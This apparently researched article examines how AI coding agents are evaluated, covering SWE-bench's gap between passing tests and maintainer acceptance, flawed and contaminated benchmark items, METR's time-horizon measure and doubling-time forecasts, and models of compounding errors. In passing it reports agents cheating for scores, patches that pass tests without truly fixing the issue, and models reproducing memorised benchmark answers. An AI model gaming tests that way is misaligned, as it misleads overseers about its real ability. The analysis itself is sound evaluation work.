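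Reviewers disagree about style and other matters, so they would reject some patches no matter who wrote them. To measure this, METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that an agent whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

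Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 problems out of 100, and maintainers would merge 25 of its patches, a raw gap of 35 points. Dividing 25% by 0.68 gives about 37%, so the adjusted gap is 23 points. METR's actual average gaps were close, at 34.9 points raw and 24.2 adjusted. Roughly half the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after the adjustment. The result was similar when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

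The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed:

- poor code quality, such as wordy code or ignoring the project's standards
- breaking other code in the project
- failing to fix the reported problem properly

The mix of failures changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate, but many of its failures were milder, because it often wrote a working fix in poor style where the older model would have failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, which was a particular weakness of GPT-5. An agent can therefore get much closer to producing acceptable work before its acceptance rate rises, which matters for anyone looking for early signs.

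METR also estimated that acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. The study is therefore good evidence that the scores were too high as a measure of usefulness, but weak evidence about whether the gap was growing.

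The agents had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human contributor whose patch had the same faults would usually get comments and send a better version. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, since the maintainers had no automated checks to consult and may have recognised some of the human fixes, which would have raised the 68%.

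These figures weren't available in 2025, but it had been clear from the start that the test scores overstated the quality of the fixes. Jimenez and colleagues warned in the original paper that passing tests doesn't guarantee reliable code, and that generated fixes were often less thorough or readable than human ones. The study that produced the figures ended just before the period that matters most here. Its newest model was Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't show whether Opus 4.5, released two months later, had closed some of the gap.

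### The flat stretch in late 2025

The opposite problem appeared towards the end of the period, when scores rose slowly while agents seemed to be improving quickly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) noted that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. During that time, developers reported a large change in what they could hand to an agent. Opus 4.6, also released in February, scored slightly below Opus 4.5 in the standard set-up, although METR estimated that it could handle tasks more than twice as long.

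OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Most of these flaws were tests that required details missing from the issue. In one problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another, from SymPy, the tests cover three bugs, only one of which is described in the issue.

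The flawed problems, 59.4% of 138, number about 82, or 16% of the whole set. If no agent could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. GPT-5 would then have been failing about one in ten of the sound problems in August 2025, and Opus 4.5 about one in thirty by November. The failure rate on sound problems would have fallen by about two-thirds while the overall score rose six points. The true drop was probably smaller, because models did sometimes solve the flawed problems.

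Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI staff had judged almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", apparently from its memory of Django's release notes.

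OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced some fixes or problem descriptions almost word for word. Gemini produced one problem's description and the exact fix, a change to a Django rule for usernames, from the problem's ID alone. This shows that the models had been exposed to some of the problems. OpenAI didn't report how many, or how many points this exposure added to their scores. These examples aren't enough to support its claim that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure.

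Earlier evidence on contamination was mixed. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about equally well on issues from before and after the start of that year, though GPT-4 did worse on the newer ones. Yang and colleagues found no link between an issue's age and SWE-agent's success. But *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time, against at most 53% for files from outside the benchmark. It also cites a 2024 finding that about a third of successful patches were for issues whose text or comments contained the solution. Brand and Denain don't consider this a flaw, because people who report real bugs often suggest a fix.

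Epoch AI, the research group that published Brand and Denain's review, had put the share of flawed problems much lower, at 5% to 10%. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. If that rate held for all 85, 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. The figure would rise to 10% if the rate also held for problems that only one or two systems had solved.

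Most of the disagreement comes from how strictly each group judged the problems. Brand and Denain rejected 35% of the hard problems they examined, while OpenAI's reviewers rejected 59%. At Brand and Denain's rate, about 48 of OpenAI's 138 problems would have been flawed, or just under 10% of the benchmark. OpenAI's reviews were more thorough, since at least six engineers examined each problem and another team checked anything they flagged. But Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict because they wanted an upper bound. Epoch AI still gives the 5–10% estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

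In late 2025, only the lower estimate was public. By that estimate, a perfect agent would score 90% to 95%, so a record stuck between 75% and 81% looked like a real slowdown. OpenAI's higher figure meant that a fault in the test could explain the slowdown, but it came out after developers had changed how they worked.

Later scores complicate OpenAI's explanation. Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% only weeks after the audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives an average of 96.0% over five trials, which leaves about 20 problems unsolved in a typical run. The model must therefore have solved at least 62 of the 82 problems that OpenAI judged flawed. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate, 25 flawed problems, would limit scores to 95%. So the plateau was not a hard limit. Either newer models had become better at guessing what the hidden tests required, or they had memorized more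 of the answers.

Anthropic's checks suggest real improvement. *Section 6*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model's SWE-bench results held up at every threshold Anthropic set for filtering out memorised solutions. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes a similar statement that Claude Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 after Anthropic excluded problems that showed signs of memorisation. The post objects that Anthropic didn't say which problems it had flagged. A filter could also miss a model that remembers one parameter name and writes the rest of the fix itself, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done with edit_only. Some of the rise is surely real, but the scores alone can't show how much.

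By September 2026 the top three models on Vals AI's list were within one point of each other, and Vals AI had archived the benchmark. OpenAI had stopped reporting Verified scores in February and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with longer tasks. The best score on Pro's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated from an audit that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

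## Measuring progress by the length of task an agent can finish

A SWE-bench score can't rise above 100%, and it doesn't show how long a task an agent can finish. In March 2025 METR published the time horizon, which is the time an expert needs for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. This measure has no fixed maximum. Readers could extend the line on the graph to estimate when agents would finish tasks that take an expert several hours, but the estimated date varied by more than half a year depending on which part of the line they extended.

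### Timing experts, running agents and fitting a curve

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR described the method in a paper first titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and later renamed *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They used 170 tasks, nearly all from three sets:

- 66 single steps in software work, which take a person between one and 30 seconds
- 97 tasks from HCAST, a set of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take between a minute and 30 hours
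- seven research problems in machine learning, each set at eight hours

Some examples give a sense of the range:

| Task | Expert's time |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script out of four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script to convert data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
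| Rewrite a trading simulator for graphics chips, aiming to make it 30 times faster | 8 hours |

The first step is to time people doing the tasks. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. It collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, METR's researchers estimated the length.

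METR runs each agent on each task several times (about eight in the original study, six now) and marks every run as a success or a failure. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent got its score by cheating.

METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as a logistic function of β(log h − log t). When t equals h, p is 50% for any β. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures.

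For example, GPT-5's published 50% horizon was 137 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, which fit the curve only if β is about 0.8. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 will succeed 66% of the time on a one-hour task and 26% of the time on an eight-hour one. Success may fall with length because a longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong, an idea that *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) develops.

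The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

The result measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can keep running. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours. An agent also can't reach a long horizon by doing many short jobs, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) adds that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is, although people have cited the chart in arguments about both.

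### Horizons from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 55 minutes | 1.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | 1.0 |
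| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) | 1.1, corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | November 2026 update |

The GPT-4 figure comes from the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo listed METR's figures for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Small differences between rows mean little. For example, the revised version of METR's paper gives 110 minutes for o3 instead of 92.

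METR changed the measure twice in early 2026. In January it released version 1.1, with 228 tasks, including more long ones. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind the original figures had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less, which was too short for the newest models. In March it corrected a mistake in regularization, a term that statisticians add to a fit to keep its parameters from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by about two and a half hours. That change was small compared with the uncertainty, since the news site Aigazine gives the original interval as 6 to nearly 98 hours.

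The intervals are so wide because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. Cotra counted 19 tasks in METR's set that were estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. At that point it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

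The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks. Faisal reports that the horizon was still doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and that models including GPT-6 Astra had reached a horizon of about a working week.

Progress in 2025 looked much slower at an 80% success rate than at 50%. METR estimated the 80% horizon at about 20 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25 minutes for GPT-5 and a little under half an hour for Opus 4.5. The 50% horizon grew about fivefold over the same nine months. This was unexpected, because Kwa and colleagues had found that the two horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days at 80% and every 207 days at 50%.

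Part of the divergence between the 50% and 80% figures may come from how the curve is fitted. Commenters noticed at the time that Opus 4.5 had failed some tasks that take a person less than a minute. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% point and can raise the 50% point. Someone who watched only the 80% figure in 2025 would have seen almost no sign of a change coming.

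Kwa and colleagues also read transcripts of failed runs to see how the models' mistakes had changed. Of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. For o1, a reasoning model from 2024, repetition caused only two of 32 failures, while half came from giving up too early. The two samples aren't directly comparable, because o1 had solved many of the easier tasks and so failed on harder ones. But AutoGPT users had also complained about it getting stuck in loops, so the transcripts suggest progress on a problem that mattered outside the test.

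### Seven months or four

Predicting from the graph when agents would finish five-hour tasks requires a starting horizon and a doubling time. Going from one hour to five takes about 2.3 doublings, since two doublings give four hours and three give eight. That is just over 16 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or a little over nine if it doubles every four.

| Starting point | Doublings to reach 5 hours | Date at 7 months each | Date at 4 months each |
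|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, 4 minutes (hypothetical) | 6.2 | November 2026 | April 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025, about 1 hour | 2.3 | mid-2026 | December 2025 |
| GPT-5, August 2025, 2 h 17 min | 1.1 | April 2026 | December 2025 |

In March 2025, a reader could have started from the task length Claude 3.7 Sonnet could finish, assumed it would double every four months, and predicted when agents would reach the length Opus 4.5 later achieved. The predicted date would have been within a few weeks of Opus 4.5's release, about nine months later. If the reader had assumed a doubling every seven months, the predicted date would have been more than half a year too late.

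The estimate for Opus 4.5 fits the four-month pace, but one measurement this uncertain couldn't settle which pace was right. If the model's true horizon was at the bottom of METR's interval, 1 hour 49 minutes, the horizon had doubled only once in the nine months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If it was at the top, the doubling time was about two months. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise the estimates for all models together. For that reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any single model.

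The GPT-4 row is hypothetical because nobody had the graph when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. By METR's later figures, the length of task a model could finish rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to four minutes for GPT-4. That is 6.9 doublings in the 49 months between the two releases, or about seven months per doubling. The natural forecast, extending that pace, would have put agents that could finish five-hour tasks in November 2026, a year too late. The four-month pace would have put them in April 2025, seven months too early, and nothing in the record up to March 2023 would have supported it.

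Even in early 2025, estimates of the recent speed of progress depended on which models they covered. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about every six months, close to the long-run rate. But Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days, or less than five months, when they fitted the trend to 2024 models alone. The estimates differ because progress was slow for a while after GPT-4 and then sped up.

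In March 2025, there were good reasons to prefer the seven-month doubling time to the four-month one. The seven-month trend covered six years, and METR found that an exponential curve fitted it much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 166 to 240 days, which excluded four months. However, that interval assumed a constant growth rate over the whole period, so it couldn't show whether the rate had recently changed.

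The faster trend was based on far fewer models. METR's original note suggested a doubling every three to five months, but even the revised paper had only seven leading models from 2024 and early 2025. The note's trend implied that agents able to finish five-hour tasks would arrive between September 2025 and February 2026. That range turned out to be right, but Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in the trend. The best new evidence for it was o3, released in April 2025, which was above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

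Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using its human-estimated task lengths, and got a doubling time of only about 70 days. At that rate, agents would have reached a horizon of five hours by August 2025. The rate was probably too fast because the benchmark's reviewers had estimated task lengths for an engineer who already knew the code. Their estimates were especially low for the easiest problems, compared with METR's contractors' times, which would make the horizons of weaker models too short and the later rise too steep. This problem also gave readers a reason to distrust other evidence of faster progress.

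By August 2025, Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for that year, down from 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. The choice between the two paces also mattered less by then, because they gave dates about four months apart when starting from GPT-5, compared with about seven months when starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

METR's January 2026 revision put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. That was much firmer support for the faster trend, but it came after Opus 4.5 and after many programmers had changed how they worked. Later results agree with the revision: METR reported that within a year of Opus 4.5's release, models had gone from five-hour tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour working week, which is three doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would have taken until August 2027.

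### Objections and METR's replies

The most common complaint is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They have clear instructions and automatic scores, most can still be completed after a single mistake, and none involves working with or competing against other people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* supports this complaint with METR's own data. Kwa and colleagues had rated their tasks of a minute or longer on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as changing surroundings and limited resources. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Transformer argues that this should have been the headline result, because METR says messier tasks are more like hard real-world work.

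METR replies that performance on the messier half of the tasks improved at a similar pace, with no sign of a plateau. This supports the doubling time well, but not the horizon itself. If a messy one-hour task were as hard for an agent as a tidy four-hour one, agents would reach any given length of messy work two doublings later than tidy work of the same length. That is a delay of eight months at the faster pace and 14 at the slower one. Anyone predicting when agents would be useful at work needed to allow for this delay, but nobody had a good estimate of it.

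A related problem is that the people METR timed were new to each task. To see how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of real issues from METR's own code to the staff who maintained it, to outside contractors and to agents. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. In one issue, a program couldn't find an image file. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81. In another, a maintainer needed 20 minutes to change how a statistical routine weighted its data. A contractor spent 113 minutes on it, and the result still needed changes before METR could use it. None of the three models tested solved it in any run.

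Overall, the agents did about as well as expected from their horizons when METR measured the issues by contractors' times, and worse when it used maintainers' times. METR accepts that its times are those of someone new to the code. If the ratios from this small test held generally, a five-hour horizon would correspond to 17 minutes to an hour of work for someone who knows the code. So an agent with a horizon of several hours might save an experienced developer much less time than that.

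The human times are also uncertain. METR counts only successful attempts, and people often failed the longer tasks. Those who finished were likely the quicker ones, so the method probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are and underestimates the agents. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to the human experts, they got a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, though METR paid the experts for up to eight hours per task. The researchers think this figure is artificially low, partly because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task.

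ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for these problems. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, which at the faster pace would shift the date on which agents passed five hours by about five months. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts, and that the public data can't show whether it did.

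Equal steps on the graph may not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems from the systems' successes and failures, and compared this with the human times. Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. One possible reason is that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the human experts spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

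This matters most for the hypothetical forecast from GPT-4, whose four-minute horizon falls in the flat stretch, where small changes in ability produce large changes in the horizon. The forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more reliable, since the relationship is close to METR's straight line between one and five hours. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the systems' estimated ability without converting it to human time, and got a graph almost identical to METR's. This supports the overall trend, even if the number of minutes assigned to some models is doubtful.

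The measure may not work outside software. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields but very different horizons. Nguyen and Fithian note that, for video understanding, METR found that the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of whether an AI system would succeed.

Time horizon may also stop describing an agent's limits once the agent can do very long tasks. Cotra points out that several people can usually divide a month-long project among themselves, unlike the debugging of one failing test. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of any size by handing parts to other agents. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

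Progress is also harder to track in work that calls for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that in its November 2026 update, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on that task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

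## Why steady gains in reliability can look sudden

METR's measurements show the length of tasks agents could complete growing fairly steadily, yet many programmers described a sudden change at the end of 2025 in what agents could do. Both can be true because a long task gives an agent many chances to fail, so a small improvement on each step can decide whether it completes the whole task.

### Success over many steps

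Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets through each one with probability p, and a single unrepaired error ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the task is p^n.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.7% | 97% | 74% | 5% |

Someone who tests agents on ten-step tasks sees the success rate rise gradually from 74% to 97%. With the same improvement, someone who needs a 100-step job done sees agents go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding, while someone with a 1,000-step job still sees them fail almost every time.

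Raising reliability from 97% to 99.7% means cutting errors tenfold, or halving them about 3.3 times. In this model, each halving doubles the length of task an agent can finish. If a doubling takes four months, the steep rise in success rate from 5% to 74% takes just over a year. If a doubling takes seven months, the rise takes almost two years.

Compounding can't by itself explain why people changed their habits within weeks, but it could if many of them had a similar threshold for delegating. Halving the per-step error rate from 4% to 2% raises success on a 100-step job from 2% to 13%, which is still too low to change how most people work. Halving it from 1% to 0.5% raises success from 37% to 61%, which matters to everyone who wants better than even odds. One release can bring a gain of that size. METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was about twice GPT-5's, and in this simple model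 doubling the horizon corresponds to halving the error rate.

The same arithmetic can hide progress from people who watch short tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the number of steps H that a model can finish at a success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. To go from completing one-step tasks half the time to completing two-step tasks half the time, a model has to raise its success rate per step from 50% to 71%. Going from 64 steps to 128 only requires raising it from 98.9% to 99.5%. A benchmark of single steps would therefore show progress slowing down while the length of task kept doubling at a steady rate.

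### The half-life reading of METR's data

Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, applied this idea to METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failing for each minute the task takes a human expert, rather than for each step. The success rate then falls with task length as radioactive material decays over time, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

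If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate q and solving for t gives

t = h × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

This is 0.32h for q = 80% and about h/69 for q = 99%. The last two columns below show how long the stricter horizon would take to reach a given length after the 50% horizon reaches it.

| Required success | Share of the 50% horizon | GPT-5 (50% horizon of 137 minutes) | Delay if lengths double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 4 months |
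|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 44 minutes | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 21 minutes | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | about 1/69 | 2 minutes | 43 months | 24 months |

On this reading, agents that could finish five-hour tasks 50% of the time in December 2025 would need about two more years at the faster pace to finish them 99% of the time.

Ord found that this curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. Success among METR's human experts declined more slowly as tasks got longer. If their risk of failure were constant, their 50% horizon of about an hour and a half would imply 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at recovering from mistakes,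 or the slower decline may result from mixing people of different skill in the data.

The agents didn't fit the half-life model perfectly either. The model predicts that an agent's 50% horizon will be about three times as long as its 80% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports ratios of four to six. The ratio was more than five for GPT-5 and about ten for Opus 4.5.

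In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. A new analysis had fitted a curve that allows the risk to change, and for every AI model the fitted risk fell as the task went on. The parameter for this change was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, where 1 would mean a constant risk. Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on very long tasks and worse on short ones.

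This leaves the 99% horizon, which much useful work depends on, "deeply uncertain", as Ord puts it. The new curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but the new one gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure. Estimating one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

A falling curve also doesn't show that the risk falls within any one task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry 5%. On one-hour tasks, agents fail 27.5% of the time. On ten-hour tasks, nearly all the successes come from the safer half, so an extra hour turns only about 5% of them into failures. The hourly risk therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proves in *Within-task hazards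 of AI agents* (2026) that curves like METR's can't rule it out.

Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. The open model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of sums in which each answer depended on the one before. It got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573 of 800. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. This wasn't a coding task, but it shows that p can depend on n, which the simple formula rules out.

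### LeCun's argument and agents that repair mistakes

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, used the compounding formula to argue against language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) after another. The wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always go wrong") quotes his posts. If any one token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, he argued, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He wrote that training can make e smaller but can't remove the problem. In September 2025 he was still saying that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", this time at a New York University seminar, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

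The formula sets no limit on length, because halving e doubles the length a model can manage. Its weaker part is the assumption that errors are independent and can't be undone. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a task and can't undo any error, it needs an error rate below one in 144,000 tokens to have an even chance of success. A coding agent doesn't have to be that accurate, because it can run the tests, read the error message and fix the line. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself, in a 2024 interview, called the independence of errors a strong assumption. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra and examines whether both assumptions hold in real systems.

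Repair makes a large difference. Take an agent that makes a mistake on 3% of its steps in a 100-step task:

- If it repairs none of them, it finishes the task 5% of the time.
- If it repairs two-thirds, 1% of steps still do damage, and it finishes 37% of the time.
- If it repairs nine in ten, 0.3% do damage, and it finishes 74% of the time.

These are the same success rates as in the first table, but here the agent makes as many mistakes as before. Tests of how often a model gets a single answer right would not show the improvement. Some public evidence suggested that models were getting better at repairing their mistakes. For example, Anthropic's staff noted in late 2024 that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often. But nobody published regular measurements of this ability.

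LeCun's argument was a misleading guide to coding. Three months after the seminar, METR estimated the best agent's time horizon at close to five hours. He also said that language models can't be made factual or controllable, and success at coding doesn't settle whether he was right.

### An experiment on pure execution

Sinha and colleagues measured how errors build up on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

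Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

To find out why accuracy fell as the task went on, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models handled long histories better, but they were no better at handling errors in them. LeCun's assumption was too optimistic in this respect, because one error made the next more likely. But reasoning models stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

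The researchers then looked for the largest number of additions each model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, answering at once | fewer than 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

By the p^n formula, Claude 4 Sonnet made an error on about 0.05% of steps and GPT-5 on about 0.01%. That gap of 0.04 percentage points accounts for a fivefold difference in the length of task the models could complete.

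The paper came out in September 2025, three months before December, and gave good reason to expect that reasoning models would handle longer work, but it was a poor guide to how much longer. GPT-5 completed almost six times as many steps as Grok 4 on the paper's task, but its time horizon on METR's tasks was only a quarter longer. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Their measure of task success also gives a model no credit for correcting an earlier mistake.

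### Tasks that always succeed or always fail

GPT-5 either succeeded in all six runs or failed in all six on about two-thirds of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would produce six identical results. Failures were therefore not spread fairly evenly over tasks of similar length, as they would be if every step carried a similar risk.

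The same pattern holds across METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and the fitted success rates correct. Zhao cites another analysis that found that the task length at which an agent succeeds four times out of four is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. If every task carried the same constant risk of failure, it would be four times shorter.

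Many failures therefore seem to come from something particular in the task that the agent can't do, rather than from bad luck on one of many similar steps. A job might have 99 easy steps and one that the agent fails every time. When a new model can do that step, the job goes from never working to nearly always working. For the user, this is more abrupt than any change in the compounding model. The average over many tasks can still rise smoothly, because different tasks become possible with different models. So these jumps can't fully explain why so many programmers noticed a change at once, unless much of their work had been failing for the same reasons.

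The split makes an agent with a 50% success rate more useful than one that succeeds at random on half its jobs, provided its user can learn which jobs it handles. Learning this may be hard, as Answer.AI's staff found with Devin.

### Success within many tries as an early signal

Running an agent many times on the same task can separate what it can't do from what it does rarely. In *Large Language Monkeys* (July 2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues ran an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, 250 times on each of the 300 software issues in SWE-bench Lite, the easier set. Each try was a complete agent run, averaging 9.9 steps according to *More Bang for the Buck* (2026).

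| Tries per issue | Issues solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 5 | 29.6% |
| 250 | 56% |

These figures are more evidence against a uniform risk. If each issue had a 15.9% chance of being solved on every try, five tries would have solved 58% of them. The model needed 250 tries to solve about that many, so its chance of success must have been fairly high on some issues and close to zero on others.

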